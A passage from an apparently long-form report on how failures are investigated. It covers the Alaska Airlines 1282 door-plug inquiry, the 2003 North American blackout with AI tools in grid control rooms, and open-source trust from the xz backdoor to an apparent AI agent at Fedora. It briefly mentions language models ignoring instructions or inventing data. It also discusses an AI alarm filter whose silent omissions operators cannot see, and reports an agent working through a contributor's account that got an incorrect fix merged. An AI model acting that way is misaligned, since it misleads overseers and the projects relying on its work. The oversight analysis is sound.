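Investigators worked out the timing from production records, emails, texts, photographs, timecards and badge logs. They took statements from all 24 members of the door team and from many others, and interviewed 17 people from the 737 production line and three who worked for Spirit. They also questioned Boeing executives and inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing. Nobody admitted to knowing who had opened or closed the plug. The manager of the door team was on medical leave during the interviews and later wrote that he did not remember asking anyone to open it. One of his team leaders remembered being asked and replying that a plug needed special tools, which he did not have. He was certain that his crew had not opened it. The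 one worker who usually opened plugs had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors, but he was on leave on both days.

### From the worker to Boeing and the FAA

The NTSB asked why anyone at Renton might open a plug without creating the record, a question it could pursue without identifying a culprit. Boeing's instruction on removing parts ran to more than 50 pages, with links to other instructions, and listed more cases in which staff did not need a record than cases in which they did. Even Boeing executives described it as complex. Door workers learned on the job, mostly by doing routine tasks, and Boeing kept no list of what each had learned. Of the team members investigators interviewed, the four with less experience had worked on 737 doors for under two years, and none had ever opened a plug. Boeing had lost many older workers when it cut production after two fatal crashes of the 737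 MAX and again during the pandemic. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to 25 or 30 per cent over a decade.

Boeing had received many warnings about the instruction. It had revised the instruction substantially 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023 the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases, nine of which Boeing itself had disclosed to the FAA. From 2020 to 2023 Boeing also sent staff 12 alerts about removing parts, including a reminder about the paperwork eight weeks before someone opened the plug. These were statistical signals of failure, and people had noticed them. But most of the responses added to the instruction or repeated it, which did little to help workers who found it too complicated to use.

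The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions. In the year to September 2023, its audits at Renton recorded 68 alleged violations. None mentioned the instruction, although FAA inspectors knew it had a history of problems. The agency usually destroyed enforcement records after five years, so a ten-year pattern was hard to see. CBS News reported that Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, argued that the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's ineffective supervision contributed.

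The evidence for these wider causes is good but less direct than the evidence about the bolts. Investigators could not ask whoever opened the plug whether they had read the instruction, misunderstood it or ignored it. A search of Boeing's system found 62 earlier occasions when staff had opened or removed such plugs, all with the right records. This is only weak evidence that the instruction was workable, because the search could only find openings that someone had recorded. In a separate audit of the FAA, the Transportation Department's inspector general found similar weaknesses in how the agency planned audits and spotted repeated problems.

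It is also unclear how much time pressure mattered, and the NTSB reached no conclusion about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that factory workers had told investigators they felt pressed to work too fast. In the final report, several workers mentioned pressure, but most did not consider it excessive. The NTSB had planned to survey Boeing's workforce to find out more, but dropped the survey after a seven-week strike stopped production, because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in September 2023.

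### Why people trust the investigators

The FAA had approved Boeing's corrective actions, so it would have been judging its own work if it had led the inquiry. A 1974 law separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The NTSB does not write aviation rules or certify aircraft, so it has no earlier approvals to defend.

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use facts that its investigators collect. These rules are meant to get people to talk about mistakes, including their own.

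Companies and their workers can still face consequences. The FAA fined Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Daleo, 2026, *Boeing Quietly Paid $3.1M Fine Related to 2024 Door Plug Incident*). Boeing paid the fine, the maximum the law allowed, in January 2026 (Corry, 2026, *Boeing pays $3.1m FAA fine over safety violations*). The rules for investigators also don't bind employers, and one team leader told the NTSB that he felt exposed to reprisals as Boeing tried to work out who had opened the plug. Most readers will take a finding of probable cause that names a company as blame, whatever its legal status.

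The NTSB invites organisations with a stake in an accident to take part in the investigation. In this case they were the FAA, Alaska Airlines, Boeing, Spirit and the unions representing pilots, flight attendants and machinists. The NTSB needs their knowledge. Boeing, for example, supplied the calculations about how many bolts would hold the plug. But each party would prefer the cause to lie elsewhere. The NTSB limits this conflict of interest by including parties with opposing interests, writing the analysis itself and forbidding parties to release information without permission.

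Boeing broke that last rule. In June 2024 its senior vice president of quality told reporters that the "move crew", who prepare aircraft to leave the factory, had closed the plug, which investigators had not established. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to new information from the investigation. At a public hearing in August, the executive repeated her belief, but after going through the timeline she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed the plug. The episode shows why a company should not investigate itself, since Boeing had publicly pointed to a group of its own workers on evidence that did not hold up.

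The NTSB puts interview transcripts, factual reports and other evidence in a public docket. The board also considers its findings in a public meeting, as Homendy noted in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation*. Few passengers will read a docket, but they benefit because unions, rival companies, journalists and lawyers can, and some of them have good reason to look for errors.

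### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The NTSB made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. The NTSB cannot enforce them, but it publishes and grades each reply.

In 2011 the NTSB asked the FAA to require training in how to communicate while wearing oxygen masks. The FAA issued advice instead, and in 2018 the NTSB closed the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action". On Flight 1282 the pilots took off their masks but did not know they had to press a switch to turn off the mask microphones. They heard only a roar in their headsets and put the masks back on. The problem did not affect the landing, but it might have mattered in a worse emergency. More recently, the NTSB rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations after a fatal collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, according to Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of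 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to the regulator. A regulator has to weigh the cost of a rule against other uses of the money, and if the investigating agency could impose rules, it would later have to investigate accidents that those rules had failed to prevent. The drawback is that known hazards can persist for years, although the public grades make it easy to see who declined to act.

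### Learning from near misses

Near misses often teach the same lessons as accidents, without the loss of life. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Washington's Dulles airport, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

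The FAA responded in 1975 with a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA also normally waives any fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, even if the agency learned of it another way.

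In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports annually. The number cannot show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and the waiver gives some people more reason to report than others. A single detailed report can reveal a hazard, but someone with authority still has to act on it. In November 2018, between the two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, a captain complained through the system that the aircraft's manual was badly inadequate and that pilots were flying without proper information about its new flight controls. The first crash had already drawn attention to those controls, but airlines kept flying the aircraft until the second, in March 2019, killed 157 people. The reports became widely known only afterwards.

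J. Todd Inman, an NTSB board member, saw a parallel on Flight 1282. The cockpit door flew open during the decompression and struck a flight attendant. Boeing had designed the door to open when the cabin lost pressure, but neither its manuals nor the airline's mentioned this, and the crew did not know.

From January 2019 to April 2024, employees at Boeing's factory used its internal reporting scheme, Speak Up, 35 times to raise problems with the instruction on removing parts. Most of the production workers the NTSB interviewed were comfortable raising concerns with their managers. But a few doubted that a report would change anything or feared that it would count against them, and one did not believe that the scheme was anonymous. An employer cannot easily make the promise NASA makes, because the employer controls the reporter's job.

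### How much safer investigation has made flying

Flying has become far safer since the NTSB began its work. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to investigation.

The best evidence comes from particular hazards. Soon after the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and crashes of that type became much rarer in the United States. The device accounts for much of that drop, but regulators had reason to require it because investigators had shown that crews were flying sound aircraft into hillsides. When an investigation leads to better equipment, we can't cleanly separate the benefits of the two. Engines, radar, simulators and weather forecasts also improved over the same decades, and no country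 has flown modern jets without investigating crashes, so we have no comparison case.

Flight 1282 presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same type until airlines had checked their plugs, and every aircraft they inspected had all its bolts, so as far as anyone knows, the missing bolts were a problem on only one aircraft. If the inquiry prevents future accidents, it will mostly be by changing how Boeing trains people and records its work. The NTSB argued that the same deficiencies could easily have led to other defects, which is plausible, but nobody can count accidents that did not happen. Michael Graham, another board member, noted that Boeing had taken at least 20 corrective actions before the final report came out. Some of them may have owed more to pressure from the FAA, which had stopped Boeing from expanding production of the 737 MAX, or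 to public embarrassment, than to the inquiry.

### What the inquiry depended on

If the plug had fallen into the Pacific, investigators would have lost the upper bolt holes and the lines of dirt that suggested the plug had crept upwards. They also depended on records, and lost two useful ones. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days. The cockpit voice recorder held two hours of audio and kept running after the landing, so it erased the recording of the whole flight before anyone switched it off. The NTSB had been recommending 25-hour recorders since 2018.

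A finding is also of little use unless others can apply it. The FAA alerted airlines flying an older model, the 737-900ER, which has identical door plugs. Boeing began checking that crews had finished certain critical work before an aircraft moved along the 737 line, then extended the checks to its 767, 777 and 787 lines. Aviation is well suited to applying findings widely because many companies fly nearly identical aircraft and answer to the same regulators.

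Much of the remaining evidence could only have come from people. Because the cockpit recording was gone, the pilots and flight attendants had to describe what they had heard and how they had tried to reach each other. The team leader's conversation with his manager about the special tools was not written down. Another worker remembered finding the plug open on a stand, pulling it up with a strap and leaving it hanging, which no procedure called for. The veteran of the door team said he believed he was the only person who could work on every type of door. Boeing did not keep the training records that could have revealed this weakness. Detailed logs like those an AI agent can produce might have identified who opened the plug, but they would not have shown that some employees were afraid to report problems.

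Testimony has limits too, since people forget and have reasons to protect themselves and their colleagues. The NTSB never found out who opened the plug or who closed it. It acknowledged that fear of punishment at work would have discouraged anyone who knew more from saying so.

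## The 2003 blackout and AI in power grid control rooms

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. The trouble started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, where the control room's alarm software had stopped working without the operators noticing. For more than an hour, callers told the operators about problems on FirstEnergy's lines. The utilities in Ohio recorded their calls, so investigators could compare, minute by minute, what the operators heard with what they saw on their screens. The investigators of Flight 1282 had to rely on workers' memories of their conversations.

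### What a grid operator does

A grid stores little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. The frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second if they produce too little and rises above it if they produce too much. Automatic controls make most of the small corrections. Operators schedule the power stations, watch for trouble and step in when these corrections are not enough. They also keep voltages within a safe range, because low voltage can make the grid collapse and high voltage can break down insulation.

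Power spreads over every available path, so operators cannot choose which line carries it. When a line trips (protective equipment disconnects it), its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, which heat up, expand and sag closer to the ground. Operators therefore try to meet the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid be able to lose any single line or generator without overloading the rest. After a loss, FirstEnergy's operators had 30 minutes to restore that margin. They could change which power stations were running or, as a last resort, cut off some customers (load shedding).

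No one can watch thousands of readings at once, so software collects them every few seconds, estimates the state of the whole network, calculates what would happen if each important part failed, and sounds an alarm when a line trips or a reading passes its limit. Organisations called reliability coordinators each oversee several utilities. The Midwest ISO (MISO) was FirstEnergy's coordinator, and PJM was the coordinator for FirstEnergy's neighbour, American Electric Power (AEP).

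### An alarm system that stopped silently

FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The alarm program had stalled while processing one event, and new readings piled up until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. A utility can set up an alarm that sounds when the alarm system fails, but FirstEnergy had not.

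At 14:41 the server running the program failed, and its work, including the stalled program, transferred automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, sometimes took 59 seconds to refresh. The pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing, but only flat lines at the last reading they had received.

The failing servers automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08, saw that its programs were running and believed they had fixed it. They did not check with the operators, who could have told them that no alarms were arriving. The alarm system had failed before, and one FirstEnergy employee told investigators that such failures were not unusual. The earlier failures had been near misses, and staff seem to have learned from them to expect the problem more than to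 guard against it.

MISO might have caught what FirstEnergy missed, but its own software was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst correcting an error had turned off the trigger that ran it automatically every five minutes, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. When a colleague restored the trigger, the program failed again because it had no data showing that a line elsewhere in Ohio had tripped.

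Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three major lines. They were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency limits, so none was overloaded. Each had touched a tree that had grown into the space the company was supposed to keep clear. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year and cleared vegetation on a five-year cycle. These practices were normal for the industry, but a study for the Task Force concluded that they were not good enough.

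### The telephone calls

The operators had a second source of information in the telephone. The main calls, and what FirstEnergy's staff made of them, were as follows.

| Time | Caller | What the caller reported | Reaction at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | The Star–South Canton line, which the two companies shared, had tripped and reconnected | Had seen nothing at its own end |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the site confirmed the trip | No alarms, so no problem |
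| 15:35 | Two power stations and FirstEnergy's control centre in Reading, Pennsylvania | Voltage spikes and other signs of a fault | Suspected trouble on someone else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO | Losing the Hanna-Juniper line would overload another line (it had tripped four minutes earlier) | Did not recognise an emergency |
| 15:42 | Perry nuclear plant | More voltage swings, and doubts about how long the plant could keep running | In the same minute, an operator told the computer staff that something was badly wrong |
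| 15:45 | Tree-trimming crew | A tree had caused a fault, but the crew named the wrong line | Screens showed power on the line they named |
| 15:45 | AEP | Star–South Canton had tripped again and stayed off | Accepted that the line was out |
| 15:46 | Perry nuclear plant | The plant was close to shutting down | Began sending staff to substations |
| 15:56 | PJM | The Sammis-Star line was dangerously overloaded | Could not confirm it and blamed AEP's system |

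The callers were mostly right, and the quiet screens were misleading. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that more than 90 minutes still passed before the operators began to suspect their alarms. (NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the industry's reliability standards.) On an ordinary day, silence from the alarm system meant that nothing needed attention. The operators treated it as evidence against the callers, although a failed alarm system would also be silent.

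At FirstEnergy, only the alarms had failed completely. Its computers were still receiving accurate readings and passing them on to AEP, MISO and PJM. An operator who doubted the screens could have checked the position of individual switches, slowly, one display at a time. The operators didn't do this systematically because they didn't know they needed to.

The control room also made it hard for operators to combine the clues. One operator sat across the hall from the others, each kept a separate handwritten log, and there was no wall map of the network. Staff had learned on the job in normal conditions and had never practised for a major emergency on a simulator. An operator might hear one odd report and reasonably attribute it to a fault elsewhere, without knowing that a colleague had just heard another.

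The calls were also imperfect evidence. The tree crew added to the confusion by naming a line that was working. At 15:20, after FirstEnergy had twice denied any trouble, AEP began to doubt its own correct data and provisionally treated it as a "fluke". The false reassurance from FirstEnergy's screens had spread by telephone to AEP, whose instruments were working.

The calls were still the best warning available, mainly because the callers had learned of the trouble in different ways. AEP had equipment at its end of the shared line, the Perry operator was watching his own generator, and the tree crew had seen the fault happen. None of them relied on FirstEnergy's alarm program. Suppose each of three callers had a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 125 if their mistakes were unrelated, but still one in five if they were wrong only when an instrument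 they all relied on was faulty.

Believing the callers earlier would have made the emergency easier to deal with. The Task Force's modelling suggests that cutting between 500 and 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the critical Sammis-Star line in service. By 16:05 the necessary cut had grown to 1,500 megawatts, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's customer demand. The company had no automatic load-shedding scheme and could switch off few customers by remote control, so even a well-informed operator might not have cut enough demand in time.

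The Sammis-Star transmission line tripped at 16:05:57. Its protective equipment had measured high current and low voltage, which usually indicate a short circuit but this time came from overload. Similar equipment wrongly tripped other lines for the same reason, and each trip pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Within about seven minutes, the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. Once a cascade like this starts, it moves too fast for people to stop.

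### Mandatory standards and alarms for the alarms

In 2003 NERC's reliability standards were voluntary. The Task Force considered the most important of its 46 recommendations to be that Congress should make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Regulators could already put pressure on FirstEnergy. In December 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, ordered the company to pay for an independent study of the area's grid, according to the agency's chronology, *Power Blackout*. Congress changed the law in 2005. FERC then certified NERC as the body responsible for reliability standards, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007.

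Everyone on duty at FirstEnergy and MISO whose work affected the outcome already held a NERC certificate, but the examination covered routine operation and little about emergencies. Like the engineers of the Hyatt walkways, the operators had the required credentials, and the failure had other causes. The Task Force wanted operators to train on realistic simulators, some way to confirm that they could handle unforeseen situations, and computer staff to learn what operators need from their systems. Current standards require companies to use certified operators in the posts that run the high-voltage grid in real time and to train them for emergencies.

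Other rules address the silent alarm. Since 2018, operators must have a separate monitor that notifies them if the alarm processor fails. They must also tell their reliability coordinator and affected neighbours when monitoring equipment is unexpectedly out of service for 30 minutes or more. NERC had noted in 2004 that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO that it had lost a critical control room function. Another standard requires staff to repeat back spoken operating instructions to catch misunderstandings.

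Blackouts on this scale, like building collapses, are too rare to show how much these rules have achieved. North America has not had one as large since 2003. But in September 2011, four years after the standards became mandatory, a blackout cut off 2.7 million customers in the southwestern United States and Mexico. Investigators again found that operators had not known enough about conditions on neighbouring systems.

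The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 took a different form. An expert panel's final report, published by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), traced it to rapid rises in voltage and a cascade of power plants disconnecting. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported that the panel blamed a combination of factors, including the system's inability to control excessive voltage. The panel had 49 members from grid operators and regulators, and experts from two unaffected operators chaired it, according to Modern Power Systems. French and Portuguese operators supplied their data promptly, but ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* quotes the report as saying that collecting data from third parties in Spain "proved more challenging" and that some was still missing, particularly about generators that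 had disconnected. Digital Substation reported that there were also too few high-speed sensors to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, was a member of the panel and denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

### What AI does in control rooms now

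AI could help run a grid in three ways. It could give advice, such as a forecast or a summary of alarms, and leave people to decide and act. It could prepare an action, such as switching a line, and carry it out once an operator approves. Or it could act without approval. As of 2026, AI advice is in regular use. None of the projects described below lets a language model or an AI agent switch lines or change a power station's output on a live grid, even with approval.

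Conventional automation, by contrast, has acted on its own for decades. Protective relays disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second, and control programs adjust generators every few seconds. Both follow fixed rules that engineers can examine and test in advance, though relays still behaved in ways nobody had intended during the 2003 blackout.

The clearest example of AI agents in daily use comes from CAISO, which runs most of California's grid and is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro describes a system that his company, OATI, built with CAISO to review planned outages. Owners of power plants and lines must ask before taking equipment out of service for maintenance. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, and about 3,000 outages are active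 at any time. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours for each day of outages.

Each night, one of the agents now works through more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes and flags anything unusual. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the relevant passages. A third monitors critical outages and warns staff if conditions change. Some of the agents are called autonomous because an event can start them without a person asking, but they still produce only analysis and advice. CAISO's reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

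The preparation seems to have been careful. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the pilot began with several months of listening to more than 200 CAISO staff, and that OATI trained its models on past outages and CAISO's own procedures. But Khuhro is writing about his own company's product. He gives times and volumes but not how often the agents miss a conflict between outages or how closely reviewers check requests the agents have not flagged. The second omission matters a good deal because, if reviewers read only the flagged requests, the agents in effect approve all the others.

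Other grid operators use simpler kinds of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators real-time recommendations.

National laboratories are working on tools that would come closer to the operator's main job. eGridGPT, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, so software can test a proposed action before an operator sees it. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) gives a fully automated version as the next step. The same slides describe floods of 1,000 alarms an hour and present a generative AI tool that sorts alarms by location, priority and the time left to act. GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory,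 lets a user ask in ordinary language what would happen if a line failed, and passes the calculation to conventional engineering software. Its developers tested it on standard model networks, so it is further from a control room than CAISO's agents.

Speaking alongside CAISO at an industry conference in Montreal in 2026, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) described agents that follow the steps of an experienced operator. They look for overloads, find other paths for the power, choose a remedy and rerun the standard calculations to see whether it would work. PNNL also warned that language models may ignore instructions or invent types of data, and that stale data could lead to wrong answers and possibly to cascading failures. MISO's software failed in 2003 for a similar reason. It was calculating flows for a network that included a line no longer in service.

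Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the industry, divided the operator's work into making sense of events, deciding and acting. EPRI's plans for future control rooms use AI in all three but keep a human involved and preserve manual control. More such tools are likely, because the US Department of Energy is paying for AI to support grid operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). Some regulators are already uneasy about relying on AI. An article listed in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* covers a New York audit of utilities that warned of a "growing dependency".

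### Whether a certified person must be in charge

In comments to the Department of Energy, NERC supported new technology that makes the grid more reliable and promised to monitor the risks of AI. It named the extra demand for electricity and the need for stronger cybersecurity, neither of which involves an operator accepting bad advice from an AI system.

The existing standards, which FERC approves, partly settle the question of authority. They require a certified operator in each real-time post, and NERC defines a system operator as an individual who operates the grid or directs its operation from a control centre, so a company could not meet the requirement with an AI agent. The standards specify much less about what that person must do when software makes recommendations. They do not require operators to reach their own view before accepting a recommendation, and they have long allowed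 automatic equipment to act in real time. An operator who approved every suggestion within seconds would still be certified and on duty, though an engineer who sealed drawings that way would be failing to exercise responsible charge.

Operators also need to be able to use their authority without fear of punishment. FirstEnergy's operators were allowed, and in an emergency required, to cut off customers, but such decisions are rare and unpopular. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines. If AI joins the control room, that protection should probably extend to an operator who rejects its advice and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, following the advice will be safer for the operator's career, and the operator's judgment will be a weak check on the AI.

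### Speed, complexity and retiring staff

Speed is the usual argument for more automation, and it is a good one for the last few minutes of the 2003 blackout, when only machines could have acted in time. But automatic relays were already acting then, and some of them spread the failure because each responded only to conditions on its own line. In the hour before, the operators had enough time to act but lacked a correct picture of the grid.

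A better argument for AI is that it could have helped them form that picture. A system with access to every desk's calls and every reading could have noticed by about 15:20 that AEP had twice reported a trip, that the chart lines had gone flat, and that no alarm had arrived for an hour on a hot afternoon. Noticing these things requires attention to many sources at once, which people under pressure find hard and software can do easily. It doesn't require deep engineering knowledge.

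Grids have also become harder to run since 2003. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, customers generate their own power, and data centres add very large new demands. Singhvi pointed out that operators now handle more data and often have less experience of unfamiliar conditions. As older operators retire, they take unwritten knowledge with them. Tools like CAISO's, which can find the right procedure in seconds, make up for some of this but cannot recover knowledge that was never recorded.

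### When one system filters, advises and keeps the log

The danger is greatest if a single AI system sorts the alarms, recommends a response and writes the log. Suppose it wrongly attributes a signal from a tripped line to a faulty sensor. It leaves the trip out of its summary, recommends actions as if the line still worked, and records a sensor failure in the log. The operator sees that all three agree, but their agreement adds almost no evidence, as with the three callers reading one faulty instrument.

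The monitor that NERC requires on the alarm processor would not catch an AI filter that drops an important alarm. It detects a program that has stopped, as FirstEnergy's did, but the filter would still be running and producing sensible-looking summaries. Operators who see no alarm would then have three possible explanations instead of two: the grid is normal, the alarm processor has stopped, or the filter received an alarm and judged it unimportant.

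When someone at the Montreal conference asked how to test for events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparing the model's results with those of established methods, testing each use separately, and keeping a person involved as a second line of defence. The first two recommendations are sound, but the third works only if the person can learn about the event from a source other than the model. An operator who sees only the AI's summary cannot notice what it has left out, however experienced or well certified the operator is. That experience may also fade when software does most of the work.

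Outside callers could still provide a check, as AEP and the Perry plant did in 2003. But neighbouring utilities and power stations are under the same pressure to automate. If they all bought the same alarm filter, built on the same model version, it might suppress the same signal in every control room, and nobody would call to report it. FirstEnergy's backup server failed in a similar way, because it inherited the main server's fault when it took over the work. Agents at different companies could also exchange warnings faster than people do, and would keep sending them when a person might hesitate to call a third time. That would be an improvement as long as the warnings reached a person and didn't just become more input for the filter.

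Utilities can keep the channels separate without giving up the benefits of AI. They can leave the original alarms visible and display how many the filter has suppressed, so that an unusual number attracts attention. They can feed a wall map directly from the sensors and have a different program write the log from the raw data. They can also send the filter known test alarms during each shift and check that it passes them on. These measures add equipment and noise, and operators want a filter because of alarm floods. A sensible compromise might be to let AI summarise freely on ordinary days but to treat any conflict between its summary and a telephone call as an alarm, which the operator must resolve by checking the original readings.

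Operators would need to practise this. The simulator training that followed the 2003 blackout prepares them for grid failures and some failures of their tools. It could also include sessions in which the AI's summary is reassuring and plausible but wrong, and the only sign of trouble is a call from a power station operator who says something isn't right.

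## Reputation in open-source software, from the xz backdoor to the Fedora agent

People who maintain open-source software often know a colleague only by a username and a history of past work, whereas FirstEnergy's operators could at least tell which company was calling them. Maintainers have no licensing board to consult, and no public agency investigates most of their failures, so they depend on reputation more than engineers, airlines or grid operators do. Between 2021 and 2024, an attacker spent more than two years earning a good reputation to abuse it. In 2026, an apparent AI agent got an incorrect fix into an operating system's installer within about seven weeks.

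### How a volunteer earns the right to change software

Almost anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by opening a pull request. A maintainer reads it, may ask for corrections, and then merges or rejects it. Newcomers usually start with small changes, such as correcting an error message. If someone keeps sending good changes, the maintainers may ask that person to review other people's work. They may later grant commit access, which is the right to merge changes directly. A few people can also publish releases.

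Most users get this software through a distribution, an operating system such as Debian or Fedora that packages the work of thousands of projects. Packagers rarely read every line of a new release. Someone who can publish releases for a small project may therefore reach millions of computers whose owners have never heard of the project.

According to *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), maintainers judge contributors by past interactions, code quality, promptness, knowledge and respect for the project's customs. Projects also use automated tests and reviews to depend less on trust in individuals. But tests catch only the kinds of mistakes that someone anticipated, and reviewers tend to read more quickly when they trust the author.

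### Why years of good work counted as evidence

Anyone can promise to act in good faith, so the promise proves little. Years of useful work are better evidence because the work is a greater burden for a dishonest person than for an honest one. Honest contributors often use the software themselves, want its bugs fixed, and can show the work to employers. An impostor puts in the same hours for a single opportunity at the end. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal.

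Suppose earning commit access takes 500 hours and a programmer's hour is worth $60, for a total cost of $30,000. An honest contributor who gets that much back in better software and experience would do the work anyway. A thief who expects to make $10,000 from a backdoor would not, but an attacker who values it at $1 million would. The need for years of good work deterred attackers who lacked money or patience, and it made even impostors fix some real bugs, but it never proved that a contributor was acting in good faith.

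### The xz backdoor

The compression tool xz is part of many Linux systems, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone and without pay. According to *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan made their first known change to an open-source project in 2021. The change replaced a piece of code in a project other than xz with a less secure version. It looks suspicious in retrospect, but nobody noticed at the time.

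In 2022 Tan sent a patch to the xz mailing list. Almost immediately someone called Jigar Kumar, who had never posted there before, complained that Collin was updating the software too slowly. Dennis Ens and several other newcomers joined in and pressed Collin to take on another developer. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Tan was happy to do more, and in 2023 began merging changes and publishing releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key take control of affected machines. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind Tan, Kumar, Ens or the other newcomers. Schneier thought the operation's sophistication suggested a government was behind it.

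Meluso and colleagues found that coworkers can often tell when a volunteer is close to burning out. Strangers can also tell from a public mailing list. Companies that relied on xz could have read the same messages as the attackers and offered Collin money or a programmer, but the attackers offered help first. OpenSSL, which protects much of the web's traffic, had been neglected in a similar way. Cox recalls in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that it was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014. They estimated that an audit costing around $100,000 would have caught the flaw.

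Collin and Tan both signed their xz releases cryptographically, so after the backdoor was discovered, people could tell which releases each had made. Such a signature shows that two releases came from the same key holder, but it is no evidence of good intentions. The seal on the Hyatt drawings led the licensing board to Jack Gillum, whereas Tan's signature led to a made-up name.

### A half-second delay

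In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring the database's speed and needed an otherwise idle computer. He noticed that the remote login program was using too much processor time, even on failed attempts. Logins were taking about half a second too long. Freund traced the extra work to xz, remembered an odd error message that had appeared after a recent update, and kept investigating until he found the backdoor. According to Schneier, he found it weeks before the malicious versions would have entered Debian and Red Hat's Linux. Cox estimated that within a few more months they would have been running in sensitive places worldwide.

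The delay was a failure signal that many people could have noticed but very few would have investigated. Someone logging in would probably have blamed the network. An administrator who saw the extra processor use might have blamed password-guessing, which was also going on, as it constantly is on any computer on the internet. Freund had an unusual reason to care, because the extra activity was spoiling his measurements, and he knew how to find the cause. Nobody had asked him to check xz, and Tan's reputation would not have prompted anyone to check it, since by then Tan had a longer record of useful work than most contributors.

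An AI agent might have caught the delay sooner. It could time logins on thousands of machines after every update and flag an increase too small for people to notice. It could also read the suspect code without tiring, and models have become good at finding flaws this way. LWN's *Brief items*, a news column about Linux and open-source software, reported in April 2026 that one release of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an Anthropic model.

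But someone would have to decide beforehand that login times were worth watching. An agent given Freund's task of measuring a database might have shut down the noisy login program, finished the measurements and missed the backdoor. An operator could instruct agents to report anything odd, though investigating every oddity costs money and most are harmless.

### An apparent AI agent at Fedora

On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, wrote to the contributor Nathan Giovannini and copied two of the project's mailing lists. Someone appeared to be running an AI agent through Giovannini's account on Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker. Williamson thanked Giovannini for trying to fix things but called the results "kind of erratic".

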